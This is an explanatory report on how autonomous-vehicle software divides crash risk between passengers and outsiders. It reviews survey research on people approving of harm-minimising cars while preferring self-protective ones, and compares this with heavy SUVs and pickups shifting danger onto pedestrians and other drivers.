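# When passengers of autonomous vehicles want protection at other people's expense

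## How a car comes to choose between its passengers and other people

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a vehicle driven by software. Sensors such as cameras track the road and whatever moves on it, and a program called the motion planner compares possible paths many times a second and picks one to drive. Much of the case for AVs is that they could prevent a large share of the crashes that human drivers cause. In the crashes that still happen, the planner's choice of path affects who gets hurt. That may be a passenger or an outsider, meaning anyone the vehicle puts at risk who is not riding in it, such as a pedestrian, a cyclist or the occupant of another car. Protecting one can endanger the other, so the people who buy and ride in these cars have a stake in whom the software protects.

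### Room for a cyclist

A car may have to choose between its passengers and other people during an ordinary manoeuvre, such as overtaking a cyclist on a two-lane road while a lorry approaches in the other lane. If the car passes now, it has to fit between them, and any extra room it gives the cyclist brings it closer to the lorry. Hitting the cyclist could kill the cyclist but would barely shake the people in the car, while clipping the lorry would mostly hurt the people in the car.

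The car can also wait behind the cyclist until the lorry has gone by. In *How do oncoming traffic and cyclist lane position influence cyclist overtaking*, Rasch, Åkerberg Boda and colleagues (2020) found on a test track that human drivers often did this when there was little time to overtake. Waiting is safer for the cyclist, but it delays the passengers and slightly increases their risk from traffic behind. So even this cautious option divides risk between the passengers and people outside the car, but in a different proportion.

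*Drivers passing cyclists* (Rasch, Tarakanov and colleagues, 2023) measured how drivers divide risk between themselves and cyclists. Roadside sensors recorded 81 passes in a week on a rural road in Sweden. In 37% of them, the gap was under 1.5 metres, a common legal minimum in Europe (Swedish law sets no figure). Drivers left the cyclist less room when they could see an oncoming vehicle, and less still when it was close. In the fitted model, an oncoming vehicle being 100 metres nearer was associated with roughly half a metre less clearance. The researchers explain that drivers reduce their risk of a head-on collision by accepting a higher risk of side-swiping the cyclist.

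That is an inference, because the sensors recorded positions, not motives. But it is consistent with a separate study, *Drivers’ and cyclists’ safety perceptions in overtaking maneuvers*, in which Rasch, Moll and colleagues (2022) found that drivers felt less safe when an oncoming vehicle was close, while cyclists felt less safe when the car passed them close and fast. The study had only 18 drivers, in Sweden, and eight cyclists, in Spain, but the opposite result would be surprising.

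An AV's planning software handles the same situation by calculation. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) describes the physically possible paths as filling a continuous area of road. The software calculates many of these paths and needs a score for each to choose between them. Somebody has to decide whose risk counts towards that score.

That decision affects how the car drives. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) includes a simulation of a car behind a cyclist. Without ethical constraints, the car overtook at the first opportunity and left an uncomfortably small gap, but with them it stayed behind.

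Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, ran one simulated car through 683 traffic scenes and changed only whose risk counted in its score. At a T-junction, the car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle when the score counted only the car's own risk, but stopped and let the vehicle pass when the score counted everyone's. Across all the scenes, counting everyone's risk raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. These percentages would probably differ in real traffic, because the other simulated vehicles did not react to the car and the team set by hand how well other drivers could predict its movements.

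The rare case at the far end of the same scale is one in which someone will be hurt whatever the car does. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) gives a standard version. A child runs into the road just before a tunnel, too late for the car to brake. If the car stays on course, it will probably kill the child, and if it swerves, it will hit the tunnel entrance and kill its occupant. The story is based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in philosophy about diverting a runaway tram from five people towards one.

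Critics object that such cases are too rare to matter. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, thinks the comparison with trolley cases is useful even where it fails, because working out the differences helps to show what matters on real roads. One difference is that a real car has more than two options. Goodall points out that it could swerve as far as the wall allows, in case the child moves just enough to survive, which is a version of the cyclist problem with much higher stakes.

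### One number for the trade

A planner needs a common measure to weigh a passenger's danger against an outsider's. Engineers define risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, so a 1% chance of death is the same amount of risk as a 10% chance of an injury one-tenth as bad.

Passenger priority, written k, is the number of units of risk to outsiders that a car will accept in order to remove one unit of risk to its passengers. It gives a simple rule. The car protects its passenger when

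k × (passenger's risk) > (outsider's risk).

Suppose the planner can choose between only two paths. If the car swerves, its passenger has a 10% chance of dying and the outsider is safe. If it stays in its lane, the outsider has a 50% chance of dying and the passenger is safe. Both risks are risks of death, so the percentages can be compared directly.

- At k = 1, the passenger's side of the comparison comes to 1 × 10 = 10. That is less than 50, so the car swerves and the passenger carries the 10% risk.
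- At k = 10, it comes to 10 × 10 = 100. That is more than 50, so the car stays in its lane and the outsider carries the 50% risk.

Once k rises above 5, the car endangers outsiders instead of its passengers. Over a thousand such encounters, cars with k = 1 would kill about 100 people, all passengers, while cars with k = 10 would kill about 500, all outsiders.

A car with k = 1 is a harm-minimising car. It counts harm to passengers and outsiders equally and minimises the total expected harm. Many writers call it "utilitarian", after the moral theory that judges actions by the total good they do. A self-protective car puts its passengers' safety ahead of outsiders', so its k is above 1. In the extreme version, k has no upper limit, and the car would impose any risk on outsiders to spare its passengers the slightest one.

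A k below 1 would favour outsiders. Tolksdorf and colleagues also simulated the extreme case, a car that ignored its own risk. This produced the highest total risk of their three settings because the car itself faced so much of the danger.

When the car has many paths to compare instead of two, the rule is to pick the one with the smallest total of k × (passengers' risk) + (outsiders' risk). As k rises, the chosen path on the road with the lorry moves closer to the cyclist.

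Real software can weigh passengers' safety against other people's without containing a number labelled k. Goodall reproduces a table from a Google patent about a car that is stuck behind a truck and could edge into the next lane for a better view of the traffic light. The inventors gave a collision with an oncoming vehicle a magnitude of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01%, for a penalty of 2. They gave hitting a pedestrian a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, for a penalty of 1. These figures are only illustrations, but an engineer who fills in such a table sets a rate of exchange between the people inside the car and the people outside, intentionally or not.

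### Why everyone can end up worse off

At k = 10, the passenger in the worked example avoids a 10% risk, and a stranger takes on a 50% risk without compensation. Economists call this an external cost, meaning a cost of someone's choice that falls on others rather than on the chooser.

Most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes outside the car, so this is not simply a conflict between two separate groups. Suppose each person meets the situation twice, once as the passenger and once as the outsider. If every car has k = 1, each person runs a 10% risk as the passenger and none as the outsider. Setting k = 10 in every car would remove the passenger's risk but give the outsider a 50% risk, so everyone would do better with k = 1.

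Yet in either world, any one person is safer with a self-protective car. It removes the 10% risk while riding and doesn't change the risk outside the car, which depends on other people's cars.

This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each person does better by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse if all act that way. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) applied the term to AVs after surveys in which people approved of cars that minimise harm but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers.

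The arithmetic assumes that people split their time evenly between the two roles, which they don't. Someone who cycles everywhere and never rides in a car gains nothing from a high k. Someone who rarely walks may see little wrong with it, though even that person is an outsider to every other car on the road.

### A choice made at a desk

Drivers have always been able to protect themselves by putting others at risk, or to take on risk to protect others. Goodall argues that a driver who accepts a little danger to swerve around a jaywalker has made an ethical choice, even if the swerve was pure instinct. An AV's software can compare its options in a fraction of a second, when a human driver would panic. More importantly, it applies weights that people chose earlier, sometimes years before the crash, when they had time to think and consult colleagues. Most people find it harder to forgive a design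 decision than a split-second reaction.

The people who made that decision can also be identified, along with their employers, and they probably left documents behind. Goodall counts this partly as an advantage because, if the software scores risk explicitly, investigators can retrace the calculation after a crash, which they can't do with a driver's reflexes, and the manufacturer can then change the weights.

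A driver who habitually passes too close to cyclists endangers those on that driver's routes, but a manufacturer that programs its cars to do the same endangers cyclists everywhere the cars go. Suppose a setting raises the chance of hitting a cyclist by one in 100 million on each pass. No passenger would notice, but a fleet that made a billion such passes would hit about ten more cyclists.

Goodall gives an example from another patent, in which an AV in the middle lane of a motorway has a large truck on one side and a small car on the other. The AV edges towards the small car to maximise overall safety, probably because hitting something light does less harm than hitting a truck. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would then have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, who would not have been asked whether they agreed. A rule meant to maximise overall safety can therefore still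 shift risk onto one group of road users.

### Who decides

Bonnefon and colleagues name three groups that may decide how the software behaves: the consumers who buy the cars, the manufacturers that program them and the governments that regulate them. This report needs more than three groups, because the buyer and the passenger may be different people and some AVs belong to companies that sell rides.

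A buyer can compare models and reject any car that seems designed to protect strangers over the buyer's own family. Someone who hails a driverless taxi has much less say and may not know there was anything to choose. At most, that passenger can pick a different service next time.

The manufacturer decides how much weight the car gives to the safety of its passengers and of other people. Bonnefon and colleagues list three aims that may clash in this decision: being consistent, avoiding public outrage and not putting off buyers. A car that would sacrifice its owner puts buyers off. A car that visibly sacrifices pedestrians appeals to buyers only until one of these deaths is widely reported.

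A fleet operator has more reason than a private owner to care about people outside the car. It needs passengers to trust its cars, but it also answers for every crash across the fleet, whoever gets hurt, and it could lose its permission to operate after a bad one.

The regulator is the only one of the five with a clear duty to outsiders. It can impose a mandatory setting, which is one legal rule for dividing risk that applies to every car, or allow a personal setting, which each owner or passenger chooses. But the regulator also wants people to switch to safer vehicles, and a rule that buyers hate may slow the switch.

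The five do not include outsiders. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, on whom Goodall draws, distinguishes the people who bear a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it, and asks whether those who decide gain from other people's exposure. A buyer who picks k = 10 plainly does. One remaining question is why self-interest makes a collective safety rule so hard to sustain, even among people who approve of it. Another is how large a k designers may offer, if they let users put their own safety first at all.

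## Surveys in which people approved of one car and preferred to buy another

Most of the evidence that people approve of harm-minimising cars but would rather not own one goes back to six online surveys that Bonnefon and colleagues ran between June and November 2015 and published in *Science* in 2016. They recruited 1,928 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid them 25 cents each. Each survey described a crash in which somebody was certain to die and ended with an easy question about the scene, such as how many pedestrians were on the road. The researchers excluded anyone who got it wrong, typically about 10% of the sample.

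### What people thought was right

In Study 1, 182 people considered an AV that could either kill ten pedestrians or sacrifice its one passenger, and 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. They then rated how AVs should behave on a scale from 0 (always protect the passenger) to 100 (minimize casualties). The median was 85. When they rated how AVs would actually behave, the median was 70, so they expected cars to favor passengers more than they thought right.

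Study 2 (451 people) varied the number of pedestrians from one to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved and was strong at five or more.

We can use these answers to estimate passenger priority. When the car must kill either one passenger or a group of pedestrians, it spares the pedestrians only if k is smaller than the size of the group. Most people wanted the car to spare five pedestrians but not one, which fits a k between 1 and 5. The estimate is loose because some people may simply dislike the idea of a car that deliberately drives its owner into a wall.

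Study 3 asked 259 people to imagine riding either alone or with a family member. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which puts the same dilemma to language models, describes a version in which you and a family member are crossing a bridge when 20 pedestrians appear ahead, and the car can either hit them or plunge into the river with both of you inside. Respondents who imagined a family member in the car rated sacrificing the passengers as less moral than respondents who imagined riding alone did. Even so, their average rating stayed above the middle of the 100-point scale (the 95% confidence interval, the range that probably contains the true average, was 54 to 66).

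### What they said they would buy

Study 3 also asked people how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale from 1 to 100. The median was only 50 for the self-protective car, and it was 19 for the harm-minimising car when people imagined it killing them and a family member.

Which car people preferred to buy depended heavily on whether they imagined a relative on board. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, an annotated edition of the paper, notes that people were more willing to buy the self-protective car when they did. Kahl (2021), in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars*, adds that those who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the harm-minimising car. Cars carry fewer than 1.5 people on average, so most journeys resemble the solo version of the question, in which the conflict between approval and buying preference disappeared.

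In Study 4, 267 people divided 100 points between several programs three times, according to how moral each program was, how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and how likely they were to buy a car that used it. A program that killed its passenger to save ten pedestrians got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but only 33 for the respondent's own. When the program instead killed a bystander to save ten people, it scored well on all three measures. Respondents therefore generally accepted sacrificing one person for ten, but became reluctant when they might be that person.

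The data show a milder preference than Rahwan described when he told MIT News, in *Driverless cars*, that "everybody wants their own car to protect them at all costs". According to a critical commentary by Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017), respondents chose among three programs: one that minimised deaths, one that protected the passenger and one that picked at random. An even split would have given each program 33 points, so the typical respondent was lukewarm about owning a harm-minimising car but did not rule it out.

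Bonnefon and colleagues call the pattern a social dilemma because people are tempted to free-ride, benefiting from other people's restraint without showing any themselves. They compare it to parents who object to compulsory vaccination, lowering what they see as a risk to their own child while raising the risk to others. The surveys suggest that people want other drivers to have harm-minimising cars but want something else for themselves. A social dilemma also requires that everyone ends up worse off, which opinion surveys cannot establish because it depends on the risks, as in the earlier example with 10% and 50%.

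### Why a rule might backfire

The usual remedy for a social dilemma is a law that makes everyone cooperate. The 376 participants in Study 5 said whether they would support one. In each scenario, a human driver or a program could sacrifice the person in the car to save one or ten pedestrians. Participants rated the sacrifice about equally moral for drivers and programs (the median was 70), and they were more willing to require it by law for programs. But average support for a law stayed below the midpoint in every scenario. It was highest for programs that saved ten people, with a confidence interval of 33 to 46.

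The 393 people in Study 6 imagined riding alone, with a family member or with their own child, and answered questions about regulation and buying. Even those who imagined riding alone, with ten pedestrians to save, on balance opposed government regulation of the sacrifice (36 to 48). The median likelihood of considering a purchase was 59 if the government left AVs unregulated and 21 if it required them to minimise casualties.

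That 38-point drop is the basis for the paper's best-known warning. A harm-minimising rule saves lives only in crashes where the car has to choose between its passengers and other people, whereas replacing human drivers with safer software could save lives in every crash those drivers would have caused. Bonnefon and colleagues cite an estimate that AVs could eliminate up to 90% of accidents. If the rule persuaded enough people to keep driving themselves, it would therefore lead to more deaths than it prevented. Estimating how many people that would take requires a model of adoption, which the surveys did not include.

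The warning also depends on the rule having caused the drop, which Study 6 cannot quite establish. Respondents knew that the regulated car would sacrifice them, but the unregulated car could have done anything. Some may have been rejecting government interference rather than the harm-minimising car itself.

### From a survey answer to a purchase

People who move a slider in a survey give up nothing and do not have to live with the car. Bonnefon and colleagues described the drop as public sentiment "at the very beginning of a new public issue" and said that it might not persist. They also acknowledged that Mechanical Turk workers do not necessarily represent the US population. Actual purchases, such as those of heavy vehicles, are better evidence of what people will do to protect themselves.

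The surveys also offered only two extremes, a car with k = 1 and a car with no limit on k. Someone who thought a k of 3 was about right, which would fit the answers to Study 2, had no suitable car to choose. A person may therefore have preferred the self-protective car only because k = 1 felt too low, not because they wanted unlimited protection.

The surveys also present the deaths as certain. Respondents read that the car will kill them and their family, then say whether they would buy it, whereas a real buyer faces only a tiny chance of ever being in that position. Gill (2021) argues in *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* that real buyers would still care about the dilemma, because when an outcome is frightening enough, people judge the risk by how bad it is and almost ignore how likely it is. This is why plane crashes and terrorist attacks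 worry people more than ordinary road accidents do. Gill also cites research on new products in general, which suggests that people who say they will buy one often hesitate as the purchase approaches, because they start to think more about the risks.

People may also lie about being unselfish. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, tested this on 1,380 Germans, who imagined being a pedestrian whom an AV could save only by sacrificing its five passengers. In one group, which was asked directly, 41.0% said the car should do so.

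The others got a question that hid their individual answers. Some of them, for example, read the statement that the car should sacrifice the five passengers together with the statement "I was born in November or December". They reported only whether they agreed with both or neither of the statements, or with exactly one. The researchers did not know anyone's birthday, so they could not tell what any individual thought. But they could estimate support across the whole group, because about 15.8% of Germans are born in those two months. If nobody wanted the car to sacrifice the passengers, about 84% of the group should answer "both or neither", and if everybody did, about 16%. The closer the real share is to 16%, the higher the estimated support.

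That estimate was 40.1%, almost the same as the direct answer. The method does uncover embarrassing answers on other topics. When researchers used it to ask about handwashing early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the share of people who claimed to wash their hands properly fell from 94.5% to 78.1%. So the roughly 60% who said they would give up their own life for five others probably meant it, at least when answering at a computer. Mayer and colleagues did not test whether people are equally honest about which car they would buy.

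### Approval holds up better than the gap

Most later surveys also found that people approve of saving the larger group. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues, 2022) lists 13 studies, including the one from 2016. In 12 of them, the dominant preference was to save the most lives, sometimes with exceptions when the numbers were small or equal.

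This agreement has limits. When Bigman and Gray (2020) let people say that the car should treat everyone equally instead of counting lives, about 40% chose that option. Preferences also differ between countries. Takaguchi and colleagues found that 55.3% of their British respondents wanted all AVs to save the most lives, but 54.6% of their Japanese respondents wanted them always to save pedestrians.

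The gap between what people approve of and what they would buy is less consistent, but Gill found it again in the United States. Gill randomly assigned 1,006 adults to different versions of a question about whether an AV should protect passengers over pedestrians, protect pedestrians over passengers, or give neither priority. Significantly more people chose to protect passengers when asked about a car for their own use than when asked about AVs in general. This was true whether they imagined buying or renting the car, so the preference may carry over to people who never own an AV.

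Gill also tried three ways of closing the gap. Some respondents read that most people in earlier research had chosen to protect pedestrians or to give no priority. Others learned that the car would give no priority by default, and a third group learned that other people would be able to see which setting they had chosen. None of these made a significant difference. The choices were hypothetical, so this is weak evidence about how a default would work in an actual car, but it suggests that the preference is stable enough to withstand mild social pressure.

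Takaguchi and colleagues got a different result when they surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan. Within each country, the most popular program was the same whether people were choosing for everyone or for themselves. In Britain, 45.7% would buy the car that saved the most lives, and 23.4% the one that always saved its occupants. In Japan, 56.9% would buy the car that always saved pedestrians, and 15.6% the one that saved its occupants.

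The gap reappeared when the researchers asked people to imagine that a young relative would often ride in the car. The share choosing the self-protective car then rose to 57% in Britain and 40.2% in Japan. This fits Kahl's observation about Study 3. Many people seem willing to accept some danger for themselves but not for their children, and concern for family may largely explain why people approve of one car and prefer to buy another.

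Takaguchi and colleagues also measured willingness to pay. They showed people pairs of cars with different programs and prices, from £15,000 to £23,000, and worked out what price difference would make up for a program the person disliked. The average British respondent would have wanted a discount of about £3,170 to take a self-protective car instead of a harm-minimising one, and the average Japanese respondent about £6,470. British respondents would have wanted a discount of about £10,700 on a car that always saved pedestrians, whereas Japanese respondents would have paid about £4,180 extra for it. The £10,700 figure is an extrapolation, because prices in the survey differed by at most £8,000.

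Despite these averages, 65 of the 186 British respondents and 105 of the 346 Japanese respondents preferred the self-protective car to the harm-minimising one. A third of the market could be enough for a manufacturer to do good business. In China, the average went the other way. Takaguchi and colleagues report that Liu and Liu (2021) surveyed 580 people there and found them willing to pay more for a car that protected its occupants.

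A second Chinese survey suggests that how a program is described can matter more than what it does. Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, asked 460 people about several programs for a car that could save five pedestrians by sacrificing its owner or a single pedestrian. As in other surveys, approval exceeded willingness to buy: 55.65% would choose the harm-minimising program as designers, but only 44.13% would buy a car that used it. However, an "egoist" car that put its owner first was no more popular, with 41.52% willing to buy it.

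The most popular option was a "hybrid" car, which 77.39% would buy. It put its owner ahead of pedestrians but saved the larger number when only pedestrians were at risk. Sui presents the result as support for a balance between avoiding self-sacrifice and minimising harm, but when the choice is between owner and pedestrians, the hybrid does exactly what the egoist car does. It seems that people would accept a very high k if the car acted acceptably in other situations. Everyone saw the hybrid last, after three less appealing options, which may have made it more popular.

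Two further studies used a dilemma between one passenger's life and one pedestrian's. Zackova and Romportl (2018), in *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption*, surveyed 430 people in the Czech Republic, most of them young. Of those who imagined sitting in the car, 73.3% wanted it to run over the pedestrian, as did 79.7% of those who imagined voting on a rule for all cars. People were slightly less selfish as passengers than as voters, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *Understanding passenger acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2023), passengers were more willing to use and trust a self-protective car when the choice was between their life and one pedestrian's, but mostly had no preference when several pedestrians were at risk.

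Neither result much weakens the idea of a social dilemma. When one life is at stake on each side, a self-protective car shifts the harm to someone else without increasing the total. It causes a collective loss only when outsiders face the larger risk, and in that case passengers in the 2023 study had a weaker preference for protecting themselves.

### From the passenger seat and from the pavement

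Martin and colleagues think that the original surveys produced the conflict partly by asking respondents to imagine themselves only in the car. Respondents may not have realised that car buyers are also pedestrians, whom other people's self-protective cars would endanger. In their commentary, Martin and colleagues propose asking people to imagine both roles, and predict that more of them would then choose to save the larger number of people.

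In four experiments with 312 to 388 people each, Mayer and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to judge a series of crashes as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Those in the passenger role were always the least willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those in the pedestrian role the most willing. Still, in a sample from an online panel, even in the passenger role a majority thought the car should sacrifice its one passenger to save two or more pedestrians. And when the experimenters put more people in the car, a growing share of those in the pedestrian role accepted that the car should hit them.

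Each of those respondents took only one role. Takaguchi and colleagues came closer to what Martin and colleagues had in mind. When they asked which program all AVs should have, they reminded people that they might be either occupants or pedestrians. They also asked the same people to imagine a young relative who often rode in the car, and then one who often walked. When people imagined the relative who walked, the share who would buy a car that always saved pedestrians rose from 23.4% to 50% in Britain and from 56.9% to 74.3% in Japan.

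This is odd if people were working out what was good for their families. A child who walks to school is in danger from other people's cars, and the program in the family's own car makes almost no difference to that danger. People seem to have treated the question about buying partly as a question about loyalty. This makes purchase questions in general a weaker guide to self-interest, including those whose answers seemed to reveal selfishness.

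It also exposes a problem with Martin and colleagues' argument. Thinking about both roles gives a person a good reason to want a harm-minimising rule for everyone, but no selfish reason to buy a harm-minimising car. A perfectly informed, perfectly selfish person would vote for the rule and then try to avoid following it. Getting people to think about both roles should therefore increase public support more than sales. There is some indirect evidence that it increases support. Mayer and colleagues describe an experiment by Huang and others in which people first considered a dilemma without knowing which of the affected people they would be. Afterwards they were more inclined to save the larger number in a new dilemma.

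### Small risks instead of certain deaths

An AV overtaking a cyclist divides small risks among road users, so the most relevant surveys would ask about such risks. Krügel and Uhl (2022) showed a representative sample in Germany interactive pictures of ordinary traffic and asked where the AV should drive. Besides trying to avoid a collision, respondents were willing to take on some risk themselves to benefit other road users. The researchers suggest that the social dilemma may be weaker when the car divides risks instead of choosing who dies.

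This makes sense, because giving a cyclist a little more room is a normal courtesy that most drivers would not consider a sacrifice. But the respondents were choosing manoeuvres, not cars, and it was never much in doubt that they would approve of considerate behaviour. Gill predicts that people will judge an AV on a test drive partly by how it handles this situation, and that a car which swings wide around a cyclist into the path of oncoming traffic will frighten them. A picture on a screen does not reproduce that fear.

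Uncertainty can also change what people want for reasons other than selfishness. Kahl describes a study by Meder and colleagues in which a car could brake in its lane, with a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of killing a pedestrian, or swerve and perhaps hit a bystander. When both risks were 50%, people preferred the car to stay in its lane. When the risk to the bystander was unknown, they wanted an AV to stay in its lane even with an 80% chance of killing the pedestrian, but they did not have this preference for human drivers. Someone who wanted only to minimise expected harm would be indifferent in the first case and would swerve in the second unless the bystander's risk seemed even higher. People who say they want to "minimise casualties" may therefore not want a car that acts on every difference in expected harm.

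In the most recent study, *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?* (2026), Kim, Cho and colleagues had 1,032 Koreans choose between AVs that differed in five ways: whether the car protected the driver or the pedestrian, who was responsible for accidents, the yearly chance of an accident, whether the program could be personalised, and the price. Whom the car protected had no significant effect on choices overall. People cared about a low accident rate and about whether the manufacturer or software developer, instead of the driver, would be responsible.

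Gill's respondents gave almost the opposite answer. They divided 100 points between ten obstacles to adopting an AV, and the choice between passenger and pedestrian came first, with an average of 13.8. Another 672 Canadian students rated it the riskiest of the ten issues. But its lead was small, since bad weather got 12.1 and an even split would have given each obstacle 10. Gill's respondents had also just read about the dilemma and answered comprehension questions on it, so it must have been on their minds. The Korean respondents saw it listed as one line in a description of a car, next to the price, which is closer to how people shop.

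Buyers may care about whom a car protects even when the average result is null, because the preferences of those who want protection for themselves and those who want it for pedestrians can cancel out. Kim and colleagues did find that men, city dwellers and people on lower incomes were more likely to prefer cars that protected the driver. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that a typical buyer would turn down a much safer car because of what it might do in one rare kind of crash.

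### Whether a mandatory setting would put buyers off

Researchers have tested the steep drop in Study 6 less than its influence on the debate would suggest. Takaguchi and colleagues provide the best comparison. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to buy an AV in ten years' time. Later they asked them to answer again, supposing that every AV had to use the same program.

Any mandatory setting lowered interest in buying the cars in both countries. In Britain, average interest fell from 5.13 to 4.14 if all cars had to save the most lives and to 4.13 if they all had to save their occupants, so a rule favouring passengers was just as unpopular as one minimising harm. The share of British respondents who were likely to buy fell from 74% to 47% when every car had to protect its occupants. In Japan, the least unpopular rule was to save pedestrians, and even that reduced the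 share from 82% to 60%.

This supports the finding that a mandatory setting puts people off, but it undermines the explanation that they refuse because they want more protection for themselves. Some may object to any rule that differs from their own preference, and others may dislike giving up control. *Can We Trust AI Decisions in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Asia Business Daily) describes a Korean experiment in which people trusted the vehicle more, and were more willing to buy it, when the user kept the final decision.

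Part of the fall may also come simply from having to think about fatal crashes, because Takaguchi and colleagues asked the first question before they described the programs and the people whom each would let die. If so, a law would reduce sales less than the survey implies, provided that public debate about it was not too graphic.

The researchers conclude that letting people choose a personal setting would lead to the highest uptake. About 77% of the British respondents and 79% of the Japanese were likely to buy at least one of the three cars, close to the share who were interested at the start. But the researchers worked this out by adding up the answers about the three mandatory settings. They did not ask how likely people were to buy a car if their neighbours could choose a setting too, and a buyer who wanted to protect pedestrians might feel differently about AVs if a third of them were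 self-protective.

Averages may be the wrong measure, because a new product depends first on its keenest customers. Gill looked separately at the 24% of respondents who were most interested in buying an AV. They were younger and more often male than the rest, and significantly more likely to want the car to protect passengers over pedestrians. They wanted this for other people's cars as well as their own, so they did not show the conflict that Bonnefon and colleagues described. A harm-minimising rule would require the biggest concession from the customers manufacturers need first, who do not approve of it even in principle.

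## Heavy vehicles as a market for protection at others' expense

For decades, car buyers have been able to protect themselves at other people's expense by choosing a heavier vehicle. Unlike survey answers, these purchases cost money, and most Americans now buy large vehicles. In 2021, 78% of the new passenger vehicles that Americans bought or leased were light trucks, a class that includes sport utility vehicles (SUVs), pickups and vans, according to *The Effect of Front-end Vehicle Height on Pedestrian Death Risk* (Tyndall, 2024).

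### A heavy car meets a light one

Suppose two cars collide head-on at 50 km/h each and crumple into a single wreck. If they weigh the same, both stop, and the speed of everyone inside changes by 50 km/h.

If one car weighs 2,400 kg and the other 1,200 kg, the heavy car has twice the momentum (mass multiplied by speed), so the wreck keeps moving in its direction at about 17 km/h. The people in the heavy car slow from 50 km/h to 17 km/h, a change of 33 km/h, while the people in the light car go from 50 km/h forwards to 17 km/h backwards, a change of 67 km/h.

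A larger change of speed generally means worse injuries. Buying the heavy car reduced its owner's change of speed by 17 km/h and increased the other driver's by the same amount. If the other driver then buys a 2,400 kg car too, both changes return to 50 km/h.

Even the weight of one extra passenger can cut a driver's risk of dying in a frontal collision by 7.5% and raise the other driver's by 8.1%, according to an estimate cited in *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025).

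### Why a high bonnet is dangerous

A vehicle's weight makes little difference to a pedestrian it hits, because any car is many times heavier than a person. Tyndall illustrates this with a collision between perfectly elastic objects. A 2,000 kg object moving at 45 mph would knock a 70 kg object away at 87 mph, and a 3,000 kg object at the same speed would knock it away at 88 mph.

The height of the front end matters much more. A low bonnet strikes an adult's legs and tips the person onto the car, while a high one strikes the torso or head and is more likely to push the person under the vehicle. Tall vehicles can also hide people close to them, especially children, as the US Government Accountability Office explains in *Could Blind Spots in Larger Vehicles Be Putting Pedestrians and Cyclists*.

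Tyndall studied 3,375 US crashes from 2016 to 2021 in which one vehicle hit one pedestrian, and estimated the height of each vehicle's front end from a Canadian database of car dimensions. After allowing for factors such as speed, an extra 10 cm of height was associated with a 22% higher risk of death for the pedestrian. For children, the increase was 81%, according to SSTI's *Vehicle hoods are now four inches taller and 22 percent more deadly* (2024). Only about a quarter of eligible crashes had complete records, and those crashes were deadlier than average, so the exact figures are uncertain.

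Other research supports the general finding. Robinson et al. (2025) reviewed studies of real crashes in *Do sports utility vehicles and light truck vehicles cause more severe injuries*. Scimex's *SUVival of the biggest* reports that, across 24 studies, pedestrians and cyclists were about 44% more likely to die if hit by an SUV or light truck than if hit by a car. However, Goodman, Edwards and Laverty (2025) found only a modest increase in the odds of death in British data, in *Do Sports Utility Vehicles (SUVs) Cause More Severe Injuries to Pedestrians*.

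Tyndall estimates that limiting the height of vehicles' front ends to 1.25 metres would prevent 509 US pedestrian deaths a year, out of about 7,400 in 2021. The newest estimate, from The New York Times' *The deadly rise of giant trucks and SUVs*, is that 200 to 400 fewer pedestrians would die each year if vehicles had stayed about the same size over the past 25 years. That is about 10% of the recent rise in pedestrian deaths, so most of the rise must have other causes.

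### How much danger one buyer passes on

White (2004), in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*, estimated that for each fatal crash that occupants of large vehicles avoided, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes killed other people. A driving program would need a passenger priority (k) of at least 4.3 to accept that trade. White also estimated that each million light trucks that replaced cars killed between 34 and 93 more car occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists a year.

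This well-known ratio is less certain than it may seem. In an earlier draft, White (2002) used police-reported crashes from 1995 to 1999 to estimate how the chance of a death depended on the types of vehicle involved, allowing for conditions such as weather, speeding and seat belt use. White then calculated that if cars replaced all pickups and vans, other people would have 3,695 fewer fatal crashes a year and the former occupants of those vehicles would have 1,435 more, a ratio of 2.6.

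For SUVs, the draft's ratio was only 0.44, which would mean they prevented more deaths than they caused. But SUV occupants died in just 16 of the two-vehicle SUV crashes in the sample, too few to tell whether that is true. The draft probably also overstates the danger to pedestrians. It attributes 2,225 fatal pedestrian and cyclist crashes a year to pickups and vans alone, whereas Tyndall cites a later estimate that replacing all light trucks, including SUVs, would have saved 460 pedestrians in 2019.

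Anderson and Auffhammer (2014) found in *Pounds That Kill* that being in a crash with a vehicle 1,000 pounds (about 450 kg) heavier raises the risk of death by 40–50%. Their 2011 draft used police records from eight states, covering 4.8 million vehicles in two-vehicle crashes.

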